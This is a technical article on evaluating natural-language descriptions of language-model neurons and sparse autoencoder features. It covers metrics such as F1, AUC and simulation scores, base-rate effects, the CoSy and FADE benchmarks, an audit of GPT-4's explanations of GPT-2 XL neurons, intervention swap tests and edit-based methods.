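*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that the maximum activation is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. In its test of detecting three kinds of content in text, the maximum worked best for social and governance content, and the activation at the final token worked best for environmental content. The best way to summarize activations seems to depend on the concept.

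Treating every activation above zero as a positive also loses information, because an activation of 1 then counts as much as a 9. In the cooking example, this lowers precision from 0.67 to 0.50 and raises recall from 0.50 to 0.75, while F1 barely changes, ending at 0.60. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tested descriptions written from top examples as predictors. Precision averaged 0.85 across languages but recall only 0.64, because the test also included weaker activations that the descriptions didn't cover.

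It's not clear that a description should have to cover weak activations. An experimenter can report the score at several thresholds, or weight each activation by its size, as the curve researchers did. Cooking sentences account for half of the nonzero activations in the table but 69% of the total activation (20 of 29).

### Rare concepts

When a concept is rare, a unit can fire on most of the tokens that express it and still fire mainly on other tokens. Suppose the concept makes up 0.1% of tokens, and the unit fires on 90% of those tokens and 1% of all others. In a million tokens, it fires on 900 of the 1,000 that express the concept and on 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only about 8% of its 10,890 firings are on the concept.

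A balanced test set hides this. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, the unit fires 900 times on the concept and 10 times elsewhere, so precision appears to be 99%. AUC doesn't help, because it is the same for any mix of the two kinds. The experimenter can correct precision for the real frequency q of the concept if h is the firing rate on the concept and f the rate elsewhere:

precision = q · h / [q · h + (1 − q) · f]

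This needs a good estimate of f, which takes many negatives. If f is 1%, a test with 20 random negatives will show no false firing 82% of the time.

Many tests of language-model features instead use equal numbers of activating and non-activating inputs. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a language model reads a description of a feature and labels 20 texts that activate the feature and 20 that don't. Such a test would reveal the problem with the unit above if the 20 activating texts were sampled at random from all those that activate it, since most of them would lack the concept. But it can miss a description that is too broad. Suppose a unit is active on 0.1% of inputs, and its description fits 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Then the unit is inactive on about 92% of the inputs that fit the description, yet the description's accuracy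 on a balanced set is 94.5%.

Hard negatives make the balanced test stricter. Half of the inactive texts in that study are near misses, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 inactive texts in which a similar feature fires. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that can give away the answer and inflate scores. An easy check is to score each feature with another feature's description, which should give a result close to chance.

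### Two sanity checks for metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether metrics penalize descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. They began with the correct concept labels for a unit. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, as if the description covered only half of what the unit responds to. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positives by adding false ones. A usable metric should score the altered labels lower, and it passed a test if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. They ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

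| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both | F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, average precision with the description as predictor |
| Fail missing labels (overlook narrow descriptions) | Precision with the description as predictor; AUC and balanced accuracy with the unit as detector; difference in mean activation |
| Fail extra labels (overlook broad descriptions) | Recall, AUC and balanced accuracy with the description as predictor; correlation on top-and-random samples |
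| Fail both | Accuracy, Spearman rank correlation |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. Top-and-random samples are half top-activating inputs and half random ones. Two metrics were borderline. The result for WPMI, a mutual-information score, depended on its settings, and average precision with the unit as the detector failed only when the concept was present in about half of the inputs.

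Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. If half of the concept labels are deleted for a perfect unit, with an AUC of 1, the inputs that lost their labels still activate the unit but make up a small share of the negatives. When the concept occurs in 10% of inputs, AUC with the unit as detector falls by 0.026. When it occurs in 0.1%, AUC falls by 0.00025. F1 falls by a third in both cases.

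Deleting labels at random is artificial, because a real description that is too narrow leaves out something specific, such as cats. But when Oikarinen and colleagues used real subclasses and superclasses of ImageNet categories, mostly the same metrics passed and the same ones failed. They also tested how well each metric separated correct from incorrect descriptions of units with known concepts, most of which were in final layers. Pearson correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, and cosine similarity came second. F1 scored 0.81, AUC with the unit as detector 0.76, and the difference in means 0.70. Adding a constant to every activation ruined cosine similarity's results, which is a good reason to prefer correlation.

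They present the checks as necessary but not sufficient. A metric can pass them and still miss a bad description in practice, because a drop of 0.001 is far too small to notice in a test with 40 inputs. A high score also doesn't show that the description applies to only one unit. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found more than 100 features with the label "plural nouns". A score of 0.95 for one of these features would show that the label predicts when it fires, but not that the label fits it better than the others.

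### CoSy

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for descriptions of image units. A text-to-image model generates images, usually 50, from a description, using a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept. The network then processes these images and a control set of natural photographs, and CoSy averages the unit's activation over all positions in each image. It reports the AUC and the difference in mean activation between the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the controls. This second score is close to Cohen's d and would be 1.49 for the ten sentences.

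Kopf and colleagues ran several controls on output units, whose correct label is the name of their category. Generated images activated these units slightly more than photographs of the same category did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. In four networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and between 0.44 and 0.49 for randomly chosen ones. Changing the image generator's random seed hardly affected the AUC. These controls show that the AUC separates correct labels from unrelated ones. Separating similar labels, such as "coffee mug" and "cup", is harder, and randomly chosen labels rarely test it.

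The benchmark covered 50 units from a late layer in each of six networks. Two labelling methods did well. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match images to a list of words, had average AUCs from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which searches a set of existing labels, had averages from 0.73 to 0.96, though it had an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN, which MAIA later outperformed, was near chance at 0.44 to 0.65. In a separate comparison across the layers of one network, descriptions of units in early layers generally scored lower.

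MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to generate images of. CoSy could therefore give the description "white areas" a low score even if the unit did respond to white areas.

Both of CoSy's scores fail the missing labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that evaluations with generated images tend to use such scores because they count the generated images as positives and natural photographs as negatives, even though some of the photographs also contain the concept. A metric that ignores missing labels isn't affected by this mislabeling, but for the same reason it can't detect a description that is too narrow. They suggest separately measuring how often generated inputs activate the unit and what fraction of its natural activations fit the description, then combining the two into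 an F1 score. An audit of 300 language-model neurons used this method.

### FADE

Puri and colleagues designed FADE for language-model units and kept the possible failures apart by reporting four scores.

Clarity tests whether the description is precise enough to produce inputs that activate the unit. A language model writes texts that express the described concept, and the absolute Gini coefficient compares the unit's activations on these texts with those on ordinary sentences.

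FADE's responsiveness score uses only natural text. FADE selects 500 sentences, with 50 sampled from the unit's strongest activations and the rest from across its activation range. A language model rates each sentence 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. FADE discards the sentences rated 1 and calculates the absolute Gini coefficient for those rated 0 or 2. Purity is the average precision on the same rated sentences, so it falls when something other than the concept also activates the unit strongly.

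Faithfulness measures the unit's effect on output. FADE multiplies the activation by factors from −50 to 50 while the model continues a text, and the language model rates the continuations. If R₀ is the share that express the concept when the unit is at zero, and R the highest share at any factor, then

faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

An increase from 10% to 40% gives 0.33.

One feature shows why clarity needs its own score. It responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Texts written from that description, presumably about leather belts and seat belts, didn't activate it much, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were still high, probably because the strongly activating sentences all contained "belt" and few of the others did. Including more natural sentences about ordinary belts as hard negatives would have lowered both scores.

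In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a Google model, descriptions of sparse autoencoder features scored lower for clarity and higher for purity than descriptions of neurons. Neuron descriptions averaged 0.67 for clarity and 0.61 for purity, while descriptions from an autoencoder with about 16,000 features averaged 0.57 for clarity and 0.69 for purity. With about 65,000 features, clarity fell to 0.46. The larger autoencoder probably splits concepts more finely, so a slightly wrong description is more likely to miss the concept a feature responds to.

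The ratings are another source of error. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the stronger GPT-4o on 93.4% of sentences without the concept and 79.3% of clear examples. The base-rate problem applies here too, because there were about 243,000 sentences without the concept and 20,000 clear examples. The 6.6% disagreement on sentences without the concept amounts to 16,000 sentences. Most of these probably got a 1, which FADE discards. But if a quarter got a 2, the rating for a clear example, they would make up roughly a fifth of all sentences with that rating.

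Puri and colleagues removed line breaks from their data, so features that respond to a new line got meaningless descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) makes the more general point that the choice of corpus determines which features a researcher can score.

### High simulation scores

In simulation, a language model reads a description of a unit and predicts the unit's activation on each token of a text. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and real activations. Puri and colleagues applied FADE to published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the whole sample in clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse in purity.

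Neuron 5183 in layer 19 has a simulation score of 0.77, but its purity is close to zero. It responds to names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna", as its description says, but also to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code. Puri and colleagues suspect that the describing model learned to neglect purity because its developers had fine-tuned it on descriptions that did well in simulation. Part of the gap between the two scores may also arise because the published descriptions and FADE's test sentences came from different corpora. The BERT neuron whose top sentences changed with the dataset shows how much the choice of corpus can matter.

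Puri and colleagues prefer their own description of the neuron, "Presence and significance of the word 'is'", which has much higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness. The purity scores are hard to compare because "is" occurs in a large share of English sentences. Even a random ranking would give that description moderate purity, while a description about rare names would score near zero. Sentences that are identical except for "is" or "Bryony" would give a fairer comparison.

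## Testing explanations of language neurons on constructed sentences

The simulation score, on which neuron 5183 did so well, comes from a 2023 project in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each, so the project produced 307,200 explanations. Later that year, outside researchers tested some of the highest-scoring explanations on sentences written for the test. About a third of the words that fitted an explanation did not activate its neuron at all.

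### Explaining and simulating

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as both an explainer and a simulator in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and took the five with the highest activations for each neuron. As the explainer, GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens paired with their activations and wrote a short phrase such as "days of the week".

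The simulator received that phrase and some new excerpts, but not the activations it had to predict. Suppose the real activations on "He left on Tuesday night" are 0, 0, 1, 8 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The explanation's score is the correlation between the real and predicted activations, which is 0.99 here.

Most neurons activate rarely, so a few random excerpts may not activate a given neuron at all. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that this is one reason OpenAI also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. The published scores that the outside researchers examined used five excerpts of each kind.

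Most explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". It said that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

### Explanations as sets of strings

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited these high-scoring explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated an explanation as a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and longer phrases such as "the year before 2002". The explanation is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no others. Because the set is infinite, a test can use only a finite sample of it.

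An explanation can therefore fail in two ways, and they built a set of sentences to test for each. The neuron may stay inactive on a string that fits the explanation (a miss, which the paper calls a Type I error), or it may activate on a string that doesn't fit (an extra activation, or Type II error). To find misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. To find extra activations, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and excluded the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on explanations about spelling, because it receives tokens rather than individual letters, so they used a program to judge those instead.

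Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a predictor of when the neuron activates, so precision is the share of strings fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating strings that fit the explanation. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Pairing explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00, so the explanations carry information about their neurons, but they are still far from describing all and only the strings that activate them.

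F1 had a correlation of about −0.1 with the original simulation score, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 300. Among these high-scoring explanations, then, a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better explanation. Simulation scores may still be informative over a wider range, because every neuron in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

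Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations, so Huang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from a group of them. F1 rose to 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose explanations best matched the concept, but 16 random neurons from a layer already gave 0.69. The gap was much wider for a single neuron, at 0.60 against 0.29. Much of the information about a concept seems to be spread across the layer, including neurons whose explanations don't include it.

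### Wednesday, Thursday and Philadelphia

GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron activates on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a weekly music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence that begins "Thursday is usually reserved for". It also activates on "Philadelphia" in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues found that the misses involved days without the word "on" in front of them. The neuron also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". This suggests that it responds to something like the object of "on", when that object is a day or a website. But this revised explanation doesn't cover "Every Wednesday evening" or the sentence about Philadelphia, neither of which contains "on". Testing the neuron on "Thursday", "on Thursday", "Google" and "on Google" in otherwise identical sentences would repeat the two-by-two design,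 and "every Thursday" would be a useful fifth case.

Other neurons failed to match their explanations in similarly specific ways. One with the explanation "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" activated on "themselves" but not on "herself". Another, whose explanation was the word "most" and words related to comparison, activated in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist", so it may distinguish two grammatical uses of the same word. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the other explanations.

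Some of the extra activations were on the opposite of what the explanation described. One neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and replaced the adjective with an antonym such as "drastic". The neuron's activations had similar distributions on both versions. It may respond to the size of a change in either direction, or to almost any adjective in that position. Testing "recent" or "local" would help distinguish these possibilities. Of the 100 explanations with extra activations that they inspected by hand, at least six had this problem with antonyms. More often, the extra activations were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

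### How a half-wrong explanation can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues show with a small calculation why a high simulation score doesn't rule out such errors. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong, so its precision is 0.5. The five top-activating excerpts all contain "2000", where the explanation is right. Only an excerpt that contains "2001" can expose the error. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

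1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the random excerpts reveal nothing, and the explanation can get a perfect score.

The formula ignores the possibility that the top excerpts also contain "2001". A simulator that predicted a high activation on it there would lose points, which could expose the error. Years tend to appear near one another in text, as do days of the week, so the real chance of detection is probably higher than 5p for concepts like these. It would be close to 5p for words that rarely share a passage.

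Oikarinen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their extra labels test, which correlation passes on ordinary random samples but fails on top-and-random ones. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, the correlation score fell noticeably for only 60% of real units and 44% of simulated ones. They think this is why explanations with very high simulation scores could have such low F1 scores in the audit. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source interpretability tools, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but simulation scoring favours explanations that cover most activating text, even when they also cover a lot of text that doesn't activate the feature.

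### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

The rest of the audit asks whether the neuron has the effect on the model's output that its explanation might suggest. Huang and colleagues first need a task in which the right next word depends on the concept and which GPT-2 XL can do. For years, the prompt might be "The year after 2023 is", to which the model should answer 2024. The test then has three steps:

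1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the answer is now 2001, the right answer for the source.

If the neuron encodes the year that the model uses, the swap should change the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes. A single neuron rarely has much effect, so the researchers ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept and swapped the top K% together, for values of K from 1 to 100.

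They tested six concepts, with two tasks for each. One location task was to complete "The capital of Canada is", and one verb task was to turn "they play piano every day" into the past tense. For every task, they checked that GPT-2 XL could complete the template for at least 30 words, then paired the prompts at random to make 256 pairs of base and source prompts. They swapped activations at the concept word in the first 24 layers and at the last token in later layers.

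Two other sets of neurons served as comparisons. One was chosen at random, and the other for high activations on the concept's words and low activations on the other words in the test prompts. Editing the neurons chosen by their activations had by far the largest effect. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better than random only when the explanations were about numbers, and even then they did far worse than neurons chosen by their activations.

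Swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect on the answer, and the 20% selected by measured activation, 1,280 neurons, accounted for 80% of that effect. In the middle and later layers, the researchers saw an effect only when they swapped several consecutive layers together. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough.

A neuron can fail the swap test even if its explanation is correct. Both prompts in a pair contain words that fit the concept, such as two different numbers. A neuron that responded equally to every number would match the explanation "numbers" perfectly, but swapping its activation would change nothing, because the activation would be the same in both prompts. The comparison with measured activations partly answers this objection, since those neurons were also selected for responding to the concept in general, and swapping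 their activations did change the answers. However, that selection had the advantage of using activations from the test prompts themselves.

The ranking is also a poor test of explanations for rare concepts. Only 0.3% of all the explanations were about time expressions. If the share was the same in a tested layer, about 19 of its neurons had such an explanation. The smallest group swapped was 1% of the layer, or 64 neurons, so most of them would have had explanations about something else. This might help explain why numbers, the most common concept at 13% of explanations, were the exception, but it can't be the main reason for the poor result on verbs, at 9%.

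OpenAI had already said that its explanations cover only what activates a neuron and not its effects downstream. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. The original project did have a causal measure, which Atkinson and Feucht write out as

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the model's next-token predictions when the simulator's predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones. D(mean) is the average change when the neuron's mean activation replaces them. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead, because ablation took a lot of compute and the two scores seemed to agree reasonably well. The ablation score measures how well the simulated activations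 can replace the real ones, but not whether the neuron controls the model's use of the concept, so an explanation could score well and still fail the swap.

### The zero threshold

The audit counts any activation above zero, so a value of 0.01 on "Philadelphia" would be as much of an error as a value of 10. Recall could well improve with a higher threshold, because weak activations on unrelated words would no longer count. Precision could not rise above 0.64, because a neuron that stays at or below zero on "Thursday" also stays below any higher threshold, so raising the threshold can only add misses.

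Another weakness of recall is that its formula pools both sets of sentences, so it depends on how many extra activations the search contributes. Suppose 13 of 20 fitting words activate a neuron, and the search adds 13 activating strings that don't fit. Recall is 13/26, or 0.50. If the search had added 39 such strings, recall would be 0.25 for the same neuron and explanation. Precision is more reliable, and F1 is also affected by this weakness because it is calculated from both precision and recall.

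OpenAI might also reply that it offered the explanations only as descriptions of strong activations. Some later tests follow that reading. *SAGE* (2025) and *SAEExplainer* have a language model write sentences from an explanation, and count a sentence as a success only if its highest activation exceeds half of the feature's maximum. *SAGE* takes the maximum from the feature's top ten examples, and *SAEExplainer* takes it from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Such a test ignores weak activations on unrelated words, but "Thursday" would still count as a miss. A single unusual example can also distort the results. If one text activates a feature at 100 and every other relevant text activates it at about 40, nearly every sentence will fail the test. Oikarinen and colleagues note that it is hard to find one threshold that suits all neurons. Reporting precision and recall at several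 thresholds would have made the audit more convincing.

The audit also lacks a human comparison. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's, but without scores for careful human explanations of the same 300 neurons, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from GPT-4 and how much from neurons that no short phrase describes.

### Vague wording

More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". For example, Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, pizza ingredients, or both. Many other explanations name a general category and then narrow it, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", so it isn't clear whether a question mark should activate that neuron.

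An explanation's score can depend on how it is interpreted. Suppose a neuron activates only on full stops, and a test contains five full stops, three question marks and two exclamation marks. The explanation's precision is 0.5 if it is taken to mean all sentence-ending punctuation, but 1 if it is taken to mean full stops. The audit therefore measures an explanation as GPT-3.5 interpreted it. Excluding ambiguous sentences helps, but it also removes the cases a person using the explanation would be most likely to get wrong. Vagueness can't account for all of the errors, though, since "days of the week" clearly includes Thursday.

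People normally resolve such questions by asking the speaker what they meant, which isn't possible with a stored explanation. Huang and colleagues considered restricting explanations to a less ambiguous part of English, but thought readers would then need special training. They argued that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better in that case.

### Semantic regexes

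Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a structured language for the purpose. They surveyed thousands of features by hand and added a component whenever they found a recurring pattern that the language couldn't express. These are its main parts:

| Part | Example | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
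| Field | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" and other colours |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party", but not in "green apple" |
| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | a time followed by "p.m." |

The language also has symbols for "or" and for optional parts. An explainer using it to describe the neuron above would have to choose between a day of the week and "on" followed by a day of the week, and a test could then show that the choice was wrong.

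Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe SAE features of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B in this language and in English. Accuracy was about the same, although statistical tests confirmed this for only some of the measures. The median description in this language was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two standard methods in English. When GPT-4o mini described the same feature from different samples of its activating texts, its descriptions in this language were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% and 12.2% for the English methods.

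They also tested the descriptions on 24 AI experts. For each of 12 features, participants read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. Their score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. The structured descriptions scored as well as the English ones or better on nine of the features. For a feature that responds to "expected to", the English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant took this literally and offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly.

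Brevity sometimes made a description less effective. The description `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly because the feature responds to days within full sentences. The English version, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases, which activated the feature more strongly.

Participants needed only a short introduction and one example, which Boggust and colleagues take as evidence that the language doesn't require special training. All the participants were AI experts at the researchers' own institution, so other readers might find it harder. The language is still somewhat vague, because a field is an English phrase that someone has to interpret. For example, `[:field musician:]` described a feature that responds to names like "Taylor Swift", not to words like "guitarist". The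 language also can't give a polysemantic unit a single meaning, and its descriptions of heavily mixed features were long lists of unrelated symbols.

### Better explainers

Lee and colleagues suspected that the long lists of tokens and numbers in the prompt were hard to read, so they tried showing the plain excerpts followed by the words that activated the neuron most strongly. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer but stayed at 0.17 with GPT-4, so the prompt format doesn't seem to have kept GPT-4 from finding better explanations for these neurons.

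Other work changes the explainer's task or its training. *NeuronScope* (2026) begins with a broad explanation of a neuron, breaks it into simple parts, groups these into distinct meanings and refines them with feedback from measured activations. This suits the neurons whose extra activations formed a second coherent concept. It also needs strict testing, since every meaning added to a list joined by "or" can cover more activations, even when most words with that meaning leave the neuron inactive. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to describe its own features explains them better than other models do, even more capable ones. (Revising an explanation after looking for counterexamples also raised scores in the original project.)

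*SAGE* tests how well an explanation predicts activations on new examples from high, medium and low activation ranges. This makes it easier to detect explanations that fit only the strongest activations.

### Sensitivity of SAE features

Huang and colleagues doubted that single neurons were the right thing to explain. Bills and colleagues had already tried explaining mixtures of neurons instead. They started from a random mixture, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the mixture so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated these steps. The resulting mixtures in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. But the procedure adjusts each mixture to raise the same score used to evaluate it, so the result is weak evidence that the explanations would pass an audit.

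SAE features are now the more common replacement for neurons, but they make a failed test harder to interpret. If "Thursday" doesn't activate a neuron, the explanation is wrong, because the neuron is part of the model. An SAE feature is a learned approximation, so it may fail to activate on a relevant text because its training left a gap. In one known case, a general mathematics feature stays inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead.

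Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, dealt with this by leaving out the explanation. They collected 15 short texts that activate a feature, ten from the top of its activation range and five sampled with more weight on stronger activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. When they added an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

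They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B. They kept the 2,061 that activated at least 15 times in two million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of their own examples after these were shortened. Most of the features they kept had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

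Ten texts per feature is too few for a precise score. A feature that activates on 70% of relevant texts has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, so some of the 82 are probably better than their scores. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is under 0.2%, so the 23 are hard to attribute to chance.

The generated texts could also have been at fault. To check, people compared individual texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

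Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. The selection rules excluded 79% of features in the million-feature autoencoders and 51% in the smaller ones. These rules favour common features that need little context, so the sensitivity figures may not hold for the excluded features.

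Sensitivity is the same kind of quantity as the audit's precision, but comparing the sensitivity of 0.86 with the precision of 0.64 would be biased against the neurons. Texts modelled on real examples tend to copy the surrounding words too, so a feature that activates on a day of the week only after "on" would usually still activate. For the same reason, high sensitivity doesn't show which shared property activates the feature. The method also doesn't test for activations on text that doesn't fit the explanation, which made up half of the activating strings in the audit.

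### SAE features and neurons in swap tests

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested SAE features with a swap like the one in the audit. They looked for features that carry a city's country but not its continent, and vice versa. Swapping Tokyo's country features into a prompt about Toronto should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. They trained a selector on pairs made from 40 cities to choose which features to swap, rather than relying on explanations.

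The score is the average of the accuracy on the fact that should change and the accuracy on the fact that should stay. Neurons, here single dimensions of the model's internal vector, scored about 70%. One of the four autoencoders matched that and the other three did worse. A method trained to separate the two facts scored about 95%, so the model does store them separately, but neither the neurons nor the autoencoder features match that separation well. In an early layer, editing neurons to swap the country changed it correctly 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time.

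The audit's poor result may also owe as much to how it selected neurons as to the neurons themselves. It selected them by descriptions of what activates them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead selected feed-forward neurons by using gradients to estimate each one's effect on the output. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. In a task that required working out a state's capital from one of its cities, small groups of neurons carried out individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

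## Inserting and removing words and meanings in natural text

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write sentences for testing neurons. An experimenter can also start with text that already activates a unit and change one part of it at a time. Suppose a unit activates strongly on "We'll take the coast road. Wait, the bridge is closed, so we should go inland." The unit might detect the word "wait" or a change of plan. Four kinds of edit lead to different predictions under these two hypotheses.

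| Edit | Resulting text | If the unit detects "wait" | If it detects a change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Wait, the bridge is closed | active | inactive |
| Substitution | We'll take the coast road. Actually, the bridge is closed, so we should go inland. | inactive | active |
| Insertion into unrelated text | The museum opens at nine, so visitors wait outside. | active | inactive |
| Paraphrase | The closed bridge rules out the coast road we had chosen, which leaves the inland route. | inactive | active |

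These predictions hold only if each edit changes nothing else that matters to the unit. That is hard to guarantee in text, because changing one word can also change how the text splits into tokens, the positions of later tokens, how natural the sentence sounds, and what it means.

### Deletion and substitution in Neuron to Graph

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated deletion and substitution for all 18,432 feed-forward neurons in a small six-layer language model. They took the 20 training texts that activated each neuron most, used ten to build a description and kept the other ten to test it. Their program has three steps:

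1. **Pruning.** It finds the token with the highest activation and deletes everything else. It then restores the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text. Text after the token can't matter, because this model reads from left to right.
2. **Measuring importance.** It replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding token. The token's importance is 1 − (activation with the token masked / original activation). If masking a token lowers the activation from 8 to 2, its importance is 0.75.
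3. **Substitution.** DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, proposes replacements for each important token. The program keeps a new text if its activation is at least half of that on the pruned text.

(*Neuron to Graph* prints the fraction in the second step upside down. *N2G* (2023), an earlier paper on the method by the same group, has it the right way up.)

The program combines the surviving texts into a graph of activating tokens and the context each one needs. One neuron activates on "except" when certain other words come before it. A neuron in layer 4 needs "category: reptiles" and, somewhere before it, the token "idae", which can come from the end of a scientific name such as "Gekkonidae". Another neuron's graph has three separate parts, for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase, so the method can also reveal polysemanticity.

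The graph can also predict where a neuron will activate in new text. Foote and colleagues counted a token as active if it reached at least half of the neuron's maximum activation. The graph's predictions averaged 0.67 precision and 0.84 recall in the first layer, but only 0.38 and 0.68 in the last. In the last layer, a list of the tokens that had activated the neuron, without context, had 0.20 precision and 0.81 recall. A list that also required the same five preceding tokens had 0.86 precision and 0.26 recall. The edits therefore identified useful context, but in later layers they missed much of what the neurons respond to. The test texts were all among each neuron's top 20, so these figures don't cover weaker activations.

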